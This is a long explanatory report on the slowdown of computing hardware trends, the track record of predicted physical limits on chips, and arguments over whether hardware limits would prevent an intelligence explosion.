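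Transistor counts have held up much better. Jacobs reports in *The microchip era may be ending* that Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, has processors with up to 208 billion transistors. That is a doubling about every 2.3 years from the 65,000 components of 1975. The recent pace is slower. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in late 2023 that doubling took closer to three years. Nvidia reaches 208 billion by joining two pieces of silicon in one package, so a single piece has half that many.

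Cost per transistor, Moore's original concern, has stopped falling. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) finds that manufacturing cost per unit area has risen and that shrinking transistors has nearly stopped bringing cost and energy advantages. Hutcheson, an analyst who defended Moore's law for forty years, changes his mind in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) because, he says, the cost per unit of wafer area is rising faster than density. For example, if density rises by half and the area costs 60 percent more, each transistor costs about 7 percent more. Moore's law has therefore ended if it means ever cheaper components, although the number of components is still growing at a reduced rate.

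Energy per operation is still falling, but more slowly than under Dennard scaling, which would have raised the number of switches per joule by about 70 percent a year with a new generation every two years. For AI chips today, the improvement is about 30 to 40 percent a year. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research institute Epoch AI, puts it at roughly 40 percent, as does Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. The overview also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29 percent a year. Its example is Nvidia's B200 of 2024, which does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an increase of 32 percent a year.

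Other parts of the computer industry show the same pattern. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) summarises *How far can we push computing?*, an analysis *MIT Technology Review* published in October 2026. According to the summary, Moore's law has slowed, Dennard scaling has ended, and growth in computation per joule has begun to slow. The density of magnetic storage is now growing very slowly, and the capacity of optical fibre is levelling off. The magazine stresses that all of these trends were observations about engineered systems, not laws of physics.

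### What replaced clock speed

When manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds, they used their extra transistors to add more cores. More cores help only if a program has work that they can do at the same time. Much ordinary software has little such work, but neural networks, the systems behind most of modern AI, have an enormous amount. They mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices, and millions of the individual multiplications don't depend on one another.

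Graphics processors were already suited to this. They have thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, because colouring the dots on a screen requires that. Nvidia later added "tensor cores", circuits that multiply whole blocks of a matrix in response to one instruction, which saves most of the time and energy otherwise spent fetching and decoding instructions. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium were built for this kind of arithmetic from the start. AI chips do not have unusually fast clocks. Nvidia's run at about 2 gigahertz, roughly half the speed of that Pentium 4.

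Larger packages are another source of throughput. The machines that print circuits on silicon can't expose more than about 800 square millimetres at once, so a designer who wants a bigger processor has to connect several pieces. Cerebras, a Californian company, instead makes one processor from an entire wafer. According to Jacobs, its latest has four trillion transistors. Other manufacturers stack silicon vertically to shorten the distance data travels. Shivam, in *Scaling to stacking, chipmakers look beyond Moore's Law to boost computing*, describes the drawbacks: wafer-sized processors are expensive and highly specialised, a defect in one bonded wafer can spoil the layer above it, and the links between layers are far sparser than those within a layer.

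Memory had to keep up too, since arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked and placed right beside the processor. It is now the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

Finally, each chip uses more electricity than before. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, while current AI chips draw around 1,000. Some of the growth in throughput per chip therefore comes from bigger chips that draw more power, and a buyer with a fixed supply of power doesn't benefit from that part.

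### How much of the gain in AI chips is real?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that graphics processors improve much faster than Moore's law would suggest. The claim that their performance on AI work more than doubles every two years is now called Huang's law. It holds on some measures of performance but not others. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, or doubled every 18 months. But Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, counted only 16-bit arithmetic and found growth of 36 percent a year, slightly short of Huang's law. Tensor cores and smaller number formats account for the difference between the two rates.

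A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. Common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which alone can raise a chip's rated speed up to eightfold. The gain is useful if the AI system still works as well, and developers have learned to ensure that it usually does. The shrinking can't go on, because two more halvings would take a 4-bit number down to a single bit, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink further.

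In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a thousandfold gain over ten years in how fast a single Nvidia chip could run a trained AI system. Smaller number formats made the chips 16 times faster, and more complex instructions, such as those for tensor cores, made them 12.5 times faster. Skipping multiplications by zero doubled the speed, though this works only for suitably prepared networks. Better transistors contributed a factor of just 2.5. Without the smaller formats and skipped zeros, the gain would be about 31-fold, or 41 percent a year.

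In its analysis of what buyers get for their money, Epoch AI corrects for number format by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations at half the precision. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016. According to Nvidia's specifications, the number of transistors rose from 15.3 billion to 208 billion, a factor of about 14, while clock speed rose from about 1.5 to about 2 gigahertz, a factor of only 1.3. The remaining factor of about 11 must come from getting more useful arithmetic out of each transistor in each cycle.

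The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. Across all AI chips sold, performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell.

These gains came while the cost of a transistor was no longer falling, only because designers got more arithmetic out of each one. That source of gains will probably weaken, because designers can give a chip's area over to matrix arithmetic only once, much as the gains from Moore's "cleverness" ran out when components had filled most of the surface. But peak arithmetic can also understate progress. A language model must read much of its own data from memory to produce each new word, so the speed of memory and of the links between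 chips often matters more than arithmetic. Epoch AI built an index that includes both, and its *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks step by step, grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

### Total computing power

The total computing power of all AI chips has grown much faster than the power of any one chip, because companies are buying more chips. Designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), down from sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish this from a lull between chip generations.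 The estimates are rough, and in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* the high end of most of them is about twice the low end. They also count all chips sold, including some that do not yet have a building and a power supply.

Individual sites have grown even faster. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre, Colossus 1, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the power of 1.5 million. *MIT Technology Review* reports that six of the largest data-centre companies are on course to spend more than 700 billion dollars on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice what they spent in 2025, and calls this performance bought by brute force.

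| Quantity | Up to the mid-2000s | Recent rate | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Up 30% a year | Up 2–3% a year | Nearly stopped |
| Single-thread performance | Up 52% a year | Up about 3.5% a year after 2015, probably more since | Much slower |
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every 2 years | Doubles about every 3 years | Slower |
| Cost per transistor | Fell steadily | Flat or rising | Stopped falling |
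| Operations per joule | Up about 70% a year under Dennard scaling | Up 30–40% a year for AI chips | Slower |
| Throughput per AI chip | No AI chips yet | Up 36% a year at 16 bits, 60% with tensor cores and smaller formats | Continuing |
| Installed AI computing power | No AI chips yet | Tripled in 2025 | Continuing |

Better chips are only a minor cause of the growth in compute used to train AI systems. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI estimate that 40 percent of this growth came from using more chips, 33 percent from longer training runs and 27 percent from better chips. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the same split applies to that rate on a logarithmic scale, more chips multiplied compute by 1.9 each year, longer runs by 1.7 and better chips by 1.5. If chips stopped improving, training compute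 could therefore still triple every year for as long as developers could pay for it.

Growth in training compute would become harder to pay for, though. Training costs already grow about 3.5-fold each year. If performance per dollar stopped improving, increasing compute fivefold each year would increase costs fivefold too.

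## How well have predictions of the end of faster computers held up?

Predictions that computers would soon stop improving are older than Moore's law. Transistors have shrunk past nearly every minimum size that engineers calculated for them, so people often dismiss new predictions of a limit. But forecasts of clock speed were too high. Around 2000, the chip industry expected processors about three times as fast as the ones it managed to build.

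### The smallest possible transistor

Wallmark and Marcus (1961), two researchers at the electronics company RCA, concluded in *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices* that for the devices themselves "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached". They asked how small the parts of a 100,000-component computer could be if it had to run for a month, on average, between failures. Semiconductors get their electrical properties from scattered impurity atoms, and a very small component contains so few that their number varies by chance from one component to the next. Cosmic rays can also upset small components, tightly packed ones overheat, and manufacturing tools can produce only limited detail. The full version, Wallmark and Marcus (1962), in *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices*, put the minimum at a cube about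 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) on a side. The working parts of many devices were already within a factor of two to five of that.

Nvidia's current chips have about 13 billion transistors per square centimetre, so each one takes up a square less than 0.1 micrometres wide. Part of the error came from assuming that every component has to work. Wallmark and Marcus knew this and suggested redundancy. Memory chips now have spare cells and error-correcting codes, so a stray particle that flips one bit usually does no harm.

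*Microelectronics*, RF Cafe's reprint of a 1963 magazine article, has a chart that puts the limit on component density at 10¹³ per cubic foot and the density of neurons in the brain at 5 × 10¹¹ per cubic foot. The predicted limit was therefore 20 times the density of neurons, though a component does far less than a neuron.

Ten years later, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, found much more room to shrink transistors. They calculated how short a transistor's channel could be before the gate could no longer stop current flowing through it. The voltage at each end of the channel clears mobile charge from the region around it, and the gate loses control if the two regions meet. Adding impurity atoms makes these regions thinner, but the gate then needs a stronger electric field to switch the transistor on, and too strong a field would break down the insulator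 beneath the gate. For a 2-volt transistor, the shortest channel came to about 0.4 micrometres, a tenth of the shortest then in use. In the extreme case, the channel could be 0.15 micrometres long, with an insulator 5 nanometres thick. Electrons would tunnel through a thinner insulator. They expected chips to reach the limit within a decade and to run at 10 to 30 megahertz.

People now count this as a failed limit, but it was good news at the time. Mead told Courtland in *Q&A* that 0.15 micrometres was about a hundred times smaller than anybody had thought possible. Intel's gates had shrunk to about 0.1 micrometres by 1998, and the clock speed of its fastest chip in 2004 was more than a hundred times 30 megahertz. Chips also took more than twice as long to reach 0.4 micrometres as Hoeneisen and Mead had expected.

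They had limited their claim to flat silicon transistors with a silicon dioxide insulator, "as we know them today". They also gave a lower floor of 0.02 micrometres, at which the two cleared regions meet even with no voltage applied. That figure has held up better, since Intel switched from flat to fin-shaped transistors when its channels were about 0.03 micrometres long.

Later estimates of the shortest channel fell along with the thickness of the insulator. The electrical engineer James Meindl put it at about 0.1 micrometres in 1995, assuming 3 nanometres of insulator, according to the National Academies' *Appendix D Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*. In 1998, *MOS Scaling*, by the Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr, put it at 0.06 micrometres, with 1.6 nanometres of insulator. From 1972 to 1998, the predicted shortest channel was always 30 to 40 times the thickness of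 the thinnest insulator. A gate controls its channel well only if the insulator is thin compared with the channel's length, so a forecast of the smallest transistor was mostly a forecast of the thinnest insulator. That minimum thickness depends on how much leakage designers will accept.

Thompson and colleagues expected silicon dioxide to reach its limit in chips that went into production in 2002. They also named a likely replacement, an insulator with a higher dielectric constant. If the constant is five times as high, the gate can draw the same charge into the channel through a layer five times as thick, and far fewer electrons tunnel through the thicker layer. But most candidate materials needed a metal gate, and the engineers thought metal gates would not work in such small transistors.

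Intel put both into its 45-nanometre chips in 2007, five years after the forecast date. Rattner, the company's chief technology officer, told a conference in 2008 that Intel had come very close to a limit of silicon and had solved "what seemed like an unsolvable problem". He was confident about the next generation, at 32 nanometres, but called anything beyond it "a little bit iffy". TSMC is now making its 2-nanometre generation, although these names stopped matching any measured length on the chip years ago.

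### The end of optical printing

Manufacturers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto the silicon. Light spreads out as it travels, which limits how fine a detail a lens can produce. According to Markov, the finest detail possible with the best modern optics is the wavelength divided by about 2.8. That is 69 nanometres for the 193-nanometre ultraviolet light that chipmakers used for many years.

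The industry several times expected this limit to end optical printing. In the 1980s it feared a "sub-micron barrier" and planned to switch to X-rays, according to SiliconIndia's *The triumph of modern lithography*. A 1991 forecast, reprinted in OPN's *Looking Back*, predicted that ultraviolet cameras would reach 0.3 micrometres, perhaps slightly below. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) saw no way for conventional optics to go below 0.18 micrometres but admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level".

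Chipmakers went on to use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to print the 14-nanometre generation. Flagello, a researcher at Nikon, reported in 2016 that factories were mass-producing features a twentieth as wide as the wavelength, or about 10 nanometres. Engineers had learned to distort the mask so that the blurred image had the right shape. They also split dense patterns between several exposures. Diffraction limits how close together two lines can be in a single exposure, so a manufacturer can print every second line first and the lines between them afterwards. These methods allowed features smaller than the minimum that people had derived from the law of optics, although the law itself still holds. Chipmakers moved to a much shorter wavelength in about 2019, more than twenty years after Moore's talk.

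Moore was more worried about cost. A typical piece of production equipment had cost 12,000 dollars in 1968 and would soon cost 12 million, and the industry's revenue could not keep up with that growth for long. He increasingly thought that money would determine the pace of progress. SpaceNews reported that Meindl also expected economics to end the advance of silicon before physics did. These forecasts have held up better than those about optics, since the cost of a transistor has stopped falling while the number on a chip still rises.

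In this period, extending the trend gave better predictions than calculating limits. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988), from Bell Labs, noted that the smallest features had shrunk by about 13 percent a year since 1958. At that rate, they would measure 0.5 micrometres in the early 1990s and 0.1 micrometres around 2000. This projection was about right.

### The 10-gigahertz chip

The same method failed badly for clock speed. Markov reports that industry consensus estimates had predicted 10-gigahertz processors by the 45-nanometre generation, but the actual chips ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. In 2004, Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it gave off so much heat that it needed awkward cooling.

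In 2002 the physicist Laszlo Kish predicted that thermal noise would end the rise in clock speed within six to eight years, though clock speeds ran into trouble sooner than that. Random thermal motion makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate, typically by about √(kT/C), where C is the capacitance. Smaller transistors have less capacitance and therefore more noise, and their supply voltage has to fall to limit heat, so at some point the noise flips too many bits.

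Kish, Khatri and Horvath (2010) called that prediction "too optimistic" in *Computation using Noise-based Logic*, because the trend had broken in 2003. Leakage had become a problem before noise did. Lowering the voltage would have reduced the leakage but made errors from noise more common, so designers limited the clock speed instead. Kish was right that clock speeds would stall, but noise was at most an indirect cause.

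Even forecasters with inside knowledge were too optimistic. In 1975 Moore postponed the slowdown in his forecast by five years because he knew Intel was about to release unusually dense memory chips. The chips never went on sale, because alpha particles from the packaging corrupted their data, and the slowdown began at once. Moore later blamed "too much information". In 2004, a roadmap for quantum computing forecast machines with 50 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, by 2012. IBM announced one in 2017. Markov thinks such forecasters overlooked important limits and took solutions for granted long before anyone had developed them.

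His own 2014 review repeated some warnings that now look too pessimistic. One was that chips would soon have to leave 99 percent of their circuits switched off to avoid overheating. Another, from executives at Microsoft and IBM, was that the era of multicore processors was over. Server processors now have more than a hundred cores, and AI chips run thousands of arithmetic units at once.

An Intel researcher made a better prediction in 1995, arguing that wires, not transistors, would limit the speed of chips. Wires replaced transistors as the main cause of delay in 2000. By 2014, 50 to 80 percent of the logic gates in fast chips only boosted signals along the wires.

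### Dates from the laws of physics

Other forecasters estimated when current trends would reach a physical limit. *NMR Quantum Computation*, a paper from 2000, cited an estimate that shrinking transistors would reach their ultimate limit by about 2012. In *Re*, a post to an online discussion list, Nielsen (1998) gave 2020 as the date when components would be the size of atoms and each operation would use only about kT of energy.

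Neither predicted date was close, because both trends slowed long before reaching their limits. A transistor on Nvidia's current chips takes up a square hundreds of atoms wide. If a tenth of a chip's 208 billion transistors switch in each cycle, each switch uses about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at 1,000 watts and 2 gigahertz, which is nearly 6,000 times kT.

Levitin and Toffoli's 2009 paper proved a limit on how fast a quantum system can change, but gave no date for when computers would reach it. Levitin told a reporter that they would reach it in 75 to 80 years if Moore's law continued, according to Physics Today's *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (2009). He and Toffoli had calculated that a perfect quantum computer would perform about 10¹⁶ times as many operations per second as the fastest processors of the day, for the same energy. That gain requires 53 doublings, which take 80 years at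 18 months each. If operations per joule instead improved by 30 to 40 percent a year, as they recently have for AI chips, the same gain would take 110 to 140 years. Changing the assumed rate of progress therefore moves the date by decades, though it doesn't affect the theorem.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called Levitin's estimate extremely optimistic and predicted that Moore's law would last no more than 20 years, until 2029. Whether he is right depends on whether the law is about the number of transistors on a chip or about cost, by which measure it has already ended.

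The most distant date comes from cosmology. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman pointed out that the universe's accelerating expansion is carrying distant matter out of reach. They calculated that a civilisation could collect at most about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, even if it sent out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The expansion also fills space with radiation at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a computer can't stay colder than that without spending energy. At that temperature, the Landauer limit would let the civilisation process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits in the whole future of the universe.

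"Universal Limits on Computation" (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) concluded that Moore's law can't last more than 600 years. The paper doesn't show the arithmetic, but reaching its limit of roughly 10¹²⁰ bits from a single bit takes about 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months each. Computers in 2004 were already far beyond a single bit, so starting from their actual performance gives a shorter time.

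Markov compares this estimate of 600 years, and one of 150 years based on Lloyd's limits, with the industry's own 2014 estimate of 10 to 20 years. *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* gave 30 to 40 years in 2015. The estimates differ so much mainly because each is about a different limit, and those that allow for manufacturing and cost give the earliest dates.

| Forecast | Limit | Predicted size, speed or date | Outcome |
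|---|---|---|---|
| Wallmark and Marcus, 1962 | Impurities, cosmic rays, heat, manufacturing | Devices no smaller than 10 micrometres | Beaten more than a hundredfold |
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | Strength of the insulator, tunnelling | Channels of 0.15 to 0.4 micrometres; 10 to 30 megahertz | Both beaten |
| Moore, 1995 | Conventional optics | 0.18 micrometres | Beaten |
| Thompson and colleagues, 1998 | Tunnelling through silicon dioxide | 2002 | New insulator in 2007 |
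| Industry consensus, around 2000 | None | 10 gigahertz at 45 nanometres | 3 to 4 gigahertz |
| Kish, 2002 | Thermal noise | 2008 to 2010 | Clock speed stalled sooner, mostly because of leakage |
| Nielsen, 1998 | Atomic size, heat | 2020 | Not reached |
| Aaronson, 2009 | Not stated | 2029 at the latest | Open for transistor counts |
| Levitin, 2009 | Quantum speed limit | 2084 to 2089 | Open |
| Krauss and Starkman, 2004 | Expansion of the universe | About 2600 at the latest | Open |

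### Why some limits moved

In their 1998 Intel paper, Thompson and colleagues listed a minimum thickness for the silicon dioxide insulator and a minimum threshold voltage of about 0.25 volts, set by leakage. Intel got past the first limit by replacing silicon dioxide with another material. The second has largely held because it follows from the thermal energy of electrons, which is the same in any semiconductor at a given temperature. A better insulator can bring a transistor closer to the 60-millivolt rule for leakage, but not past it. Researchers have designed switches that avoid this rule by working differently, but none has replaced the ordinary transistor in commercial processors.

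Most of the beaten limits depended on something that engineers could change, such as the insulator, the number of exposures or the lack of error correction. Markov similarly concludes that engineers can often get around the limits of a particular technology, while limits on energy and power that follow from first principles are too loose to obstruct practical computers. Limits that are both hard to get around and close to current performance are rare.

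Most thermodynamic and quantum limits have never really been tested, since chips use thousands of times more energy than the Landauer limit requires. So the fact that no one has broken them doesn't show that they are better forecasts. The main exception is the thermal rule for leakage, which has restricted every generation of chips for two decades at ordinary temperatures and voltages, far from any ultimate limit.

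The failed predictions are also less embarrassing than a list of them suggests. Several were conditional. Hoeneisen and Mead wrote about one kind of transistor, and Thompson and colleagues described what would happen without a new insulator, then helped direct attention to one. The industry's roadmap was partly meant to identify obstacles years ahead so that companies could work on them. When they overcame an obstacle, the warning about it looked like a false prediction. People are also more likely to repeat a famous expert's mistake than an accurate but dull forecast, so the predictions that are easiest to find are probably worse than average.

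The record is a good reason to distrust any predicted date for the end of faster computers, especially when the forecast depends on a single material or process. It is not evidence that limits don't exist. As the stall in clock speed showed, overcoming many limits gives little assurance that the next one will be overcome.

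## Who has argued that hardware limits rule out runaway machine intelligence?

Most of the engineers who predicted an end to faster computers said nothing about machine intelligence. A smaller group of writers thought that a slowdown in hardware progress would prevent runaway machine intelligence, or at least be a sign that it wasn't coming. Only a few of these writers relied mainly on the limits of chips, though summaries of the debate tend to list them all together.

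### Bremermann's case against brute force

Hans Bremermann was one of the first to draw a conclusion about artificial intelligence from a physical limit on computing. A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ when n is 300. The Earth-sized computer he imagined could process at most 10⁹³ bits in the age of the Earth, so it could check every combination for only about 309 choices, even if each combination took only one bit. A computer a thousand times as powerful could handle only about ten more choices. A picture made of 100 by 100 black or white dots has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, so no machine could learn to recognise pictures by checking every pattern.

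Bremermann concluded that for problems like these, "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will be". He coined the word "transcomputational" to describe such problems. According to *Transcomputational Problems*, he was writing almost a decade before anyone stated the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

A machine can avoid checking every possible solution by improving one in small steps, but Bremermann found that such searches get stuck. Imagine two switches that score ½ when both are off, 0 when only one is on, and 1 when both are on. A search that starts with both off stops there, because changing either switch alone lowers the score. When Bremermann and his programmer tried to solve systems of equations this way, the search often stalled short of the answer. They then combined solutions from several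 searches, much as sexual reproduction combines genes. This worked on one kind of problem with four variables but stalled with eight.

Bremermann was right about brute force, since computers now beat every human at chess without examining 10¹²⁰ sequences of moves. He may have worried too much about getting stuck at a poor solution, since modern neural networks learn by adjusting billions of numbers in small steps and rarely get stuck permanently.

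Bremermann's argument is not really an objection to Good's intelligence explosion, because his remedy was to look for "quality", meaning tricks and rules of thumb that eliminate unpromising options, and a machine that redesigns itself would be looking for the same things. His colleague W. W. Bledsoe had used the same conjecture to show that no computer could fetch data from memory in less than about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Bremermann pointed out that this limit on serial speed doesn't directly limit larger machines, because they can process data in parallel.

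### Vinge's warning sign

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term "singularity", wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He added that if it was never going to arrive, people might see hardware performance begin to level off in the early 2000s.

Clock speeds did stall at about that time, but Vinge had a different cause in mind. He had heard about a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in 10 to 40 years. A minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people generally believe, which could put the largest computers ten orders of magnitude behind the brain. In that case, Vinge reasoned, people might never automate the design work needed for further hardware improvements, and progress would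 then stop.

Clock speeds stalled because of leakage and heat, and would have stalled whether or not machines could design chips. The stall is therefore very weak evidence for Vinge's no-singularity scenario. Automated design has also advanced. Software has placed and connected the transistors on chips for decades, and Google has used an AI system to help lay out several generations of its TPUs.

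Even the pessimists' gap of ten orders of magnitude has roughly closed. The world's fastest computer in mid-1993 performed about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and ten orders of magnitude more is 6 × 10²⁰. The Colossus 2 data centre has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a total of about 1.5 × 10²¹. This comparison overstates the increase, because the Colossus 2 figure is for operations on 16-bit numbers and the 1993 figure is for 64-bit ones.

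In a talk to a computing conference, Vinge (2005) returned to the idea that hardware might stop improving, in a scenario he called "Legacy Software Forever". Exponential growth in hardware levels off, either because hardware designers run out of ideas or because programmers can't manage complexity above a certain level. The symptoms would include enormous failed projects and bloated software that brings less and less benefit. Research in physics and materials would eventually flounder too, and hardware would stop improving. Vinge thought that simple, repetitive hardware such as memory would probably keep getting better.

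Vinge's scenario included a "counterpoint to Moore's Law", attributed to Murphy, under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Every tenfold increase in hardware power would then raise that maximum by the same amount, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only steady growth in what computers can do. A limit on hardware would end even that growth. But Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely future that didn't involve a disaster.

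### Kurzweil and the S-curve

The best-known reply to arguments from hardware limits is the "law of accelerating returns", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil set out in a 2001 essay and developed in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil counted five successive computing technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that when one technology approaches its limits, demand for more computing drives people to develop the next. On this argument, a limit on silicon chips would slow the improvement of computers only until something replaced silicon. He expected the replacement to be three-dimensional circuits built from molecules.

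Critics reply that exponential growth in the real world is usually the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out. The physicist Theodore Modis made this argument in an article called "The Singularity Myth". *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project at Stanford, reports that his examples included world population and oil production. The usual formula for an S-curve is

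N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time at which N reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is k(1 − N/L). When N is 1 percent of the ceiling, it therefore grows 99 percent as fast as a true exponential, and measurements would hardly distinguish the two. Past growth says very little about where the ceiling is until the quantity is already fairly close to it.

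World population is a good example of extrapolation failing badly. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a famous 1960 model in which population would become infinite in 2026. Population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has been slowing for decades. Oil is a worse example for Modis. American production peaked in 1970 and fell for most of the next four decades, but it more than doubled after 2008, when companies learned to extract oil from shale, and passed the old peak. An S-curve fitted to the earlier data would have put the ceiling too low, because a new technology raised it, as Kurzweil's theory would suggest.

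Kurzweil himself says that each technology follows an S-curve and claims that a series of them adds up to an exponential, so the charge that he mistakes S-curves for exponentials is also partly unfair. His claim requires each new technology to arrive on time and to have a ceiling higher than the last by a similar factor, and five past successes don't guarantee that the next technology will do so. In *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report, the computer designer Gordon Bell said he basically supported the idea of a singularity but had trouble seeing the specific transitions that would carry the exponential from one technology to the next.

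Whether growth continues also depends on which quantity is measured. Kurzweil measured calculations per second for a thousand dollars, which kept growing through several changes of technology. Clock speed stopped growing, and nothing has restarted its growth in twenty years. A law that holds only for the trends that continued is little help in predicting which trends will continue.

Kurzweil predicted in a 2001 essay that a thousand dollars would buy the computing capacity of a human brain by about 2023. He put that capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for about 1,600 dollars in late 2022, performs roughly 5 × 10¹³ operations per second per thousand dollars with 32-bit numbers, or 4 × 10¹⁴ with 8-bit numbers. The forecast was too high by a factor of about 50 to 400. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, as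 it recently has for AI chips, the gap will close in 10 to 15 years.

Kurzweil also claimed that the growth itself was speeding up, with the doubling time falling from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by 2000. Performance per dollar is still growing exponentially, but at 49 percent a year it takes about 21 months to double, so the acceleration that gave the law its name has not continued. Kurzweil was right that engineers would find a way to continue the growth, but he expected them to need a new technology, and the leading chips are still silicon integrated circuits, redesigned for parallel arithmetic.

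Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, argued in 2005 that innovation as a whole was already slowing. He counted the major innovations listed in a history of science and technology, divided the count for each period by world population, and found that the rate had peaked in 1873. He projected that it would fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. People who cite Huebner and Modis often add the stall in clock speed as further evidence of a decline.

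Much of the decline Huebner found comes from dividing by population. The world's population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so a constant number of innovations each year would appear as a fall of nearly 80 percent in the rate per person. Such a fall may show that people are becoming less productive as inventors, but progress in AI depends on the total number of useful ideas, not the number per person. The stall in clock speed doesn't show a general decline either, since throughput kept rising.

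The philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, also criticised the extrapolation of exponential trends. Vinge replied in the same magazine that using trends for outright forecasts was "asking for embarrassment", but that the trends at least made a singularity look possible. His own forecast depended on continued demand for better hardware, which depended on programmers finding uses for it.

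### Gordon Moore's doubts

In the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* report in which Hawkins made his argument about resources, Moore called himself a sceptic and said he didn't expect anything like a singularity "at least for a long time". He admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way, but suggested that human development involved much more than intellect, such as the ability to manipulate things with one's fingers, and he didn't see how machines would reach that level of complexity. He said this would be a problem even if machines became intellectually more capable than people, so his objection doesn't depend on the end of Moore's law or on hardware limits keeping machines less capable than people.

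At an Intel conference in September 2007, Moore separately predicted that chips would reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 15 years, between 2017 and 2022 (Fortune, *Live Moira Gunn interviews Gordon Moore at Intel Developer Forum*, 2007). *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing* (Ferguson, 2007) covers the same interview, in which Moore also spoke about exponential trends coming to an end. Moore was wrong about the number of transistors, which is still rising, and roughly right about their cost.

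### Sandberg's list of bottlenecks

In 2011 Anders Sandberg asked an online discussion group what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He had just attended a workshop where some people expected the process to be much faster than society could adapt to, and others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. His candidates were economic growth, investment, gathering data by experiment, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth (how much data can move between parts each second) and delays due to the speed of light.

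In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Richard Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel assumed that a machine able to understand and improve its own design already existed, and asked whether it could become 100 to 1,000 times as capable as a human. They accepted that if the first such machine needed a supercomputer, people could make perhaps hundreds of copies but not a million, so the explosion would start slowly. They expected the number of copies to rise as hardware costs fell, and the copies to help design better hardware.

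On bandwidth and the speed of light, they answered that neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond, so replacing them with electronics could make a brainlike machine a thousand times as fast before either limit mattered. The speed of light could rule this out only if the brain were close to both the limit for biological parts and the limit for all other materials, and they saw no reason to expect that coincidence. Sandberg's own calculation supports them, because he found that a humanlike mind running a thousand times faster could still be 30 kilometres across.

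Their answer on software is much weaker. They wrote that a machine whose software was too complex for it to improve could instead move to hardware with a clock a thousand times as fast, and they thought speed increases in this range were already expected. But clock speeds had stopped rising by then and have not even doubled since. A thousandfold gain over the brain is plausible, but a machine that already runs on gigahertz chips may have used up that advantage, and it can't expect another thousandfold gain from a faster clock. A limit on processor speed is therefore a good objection to this particular defence of the intelligence explosion.

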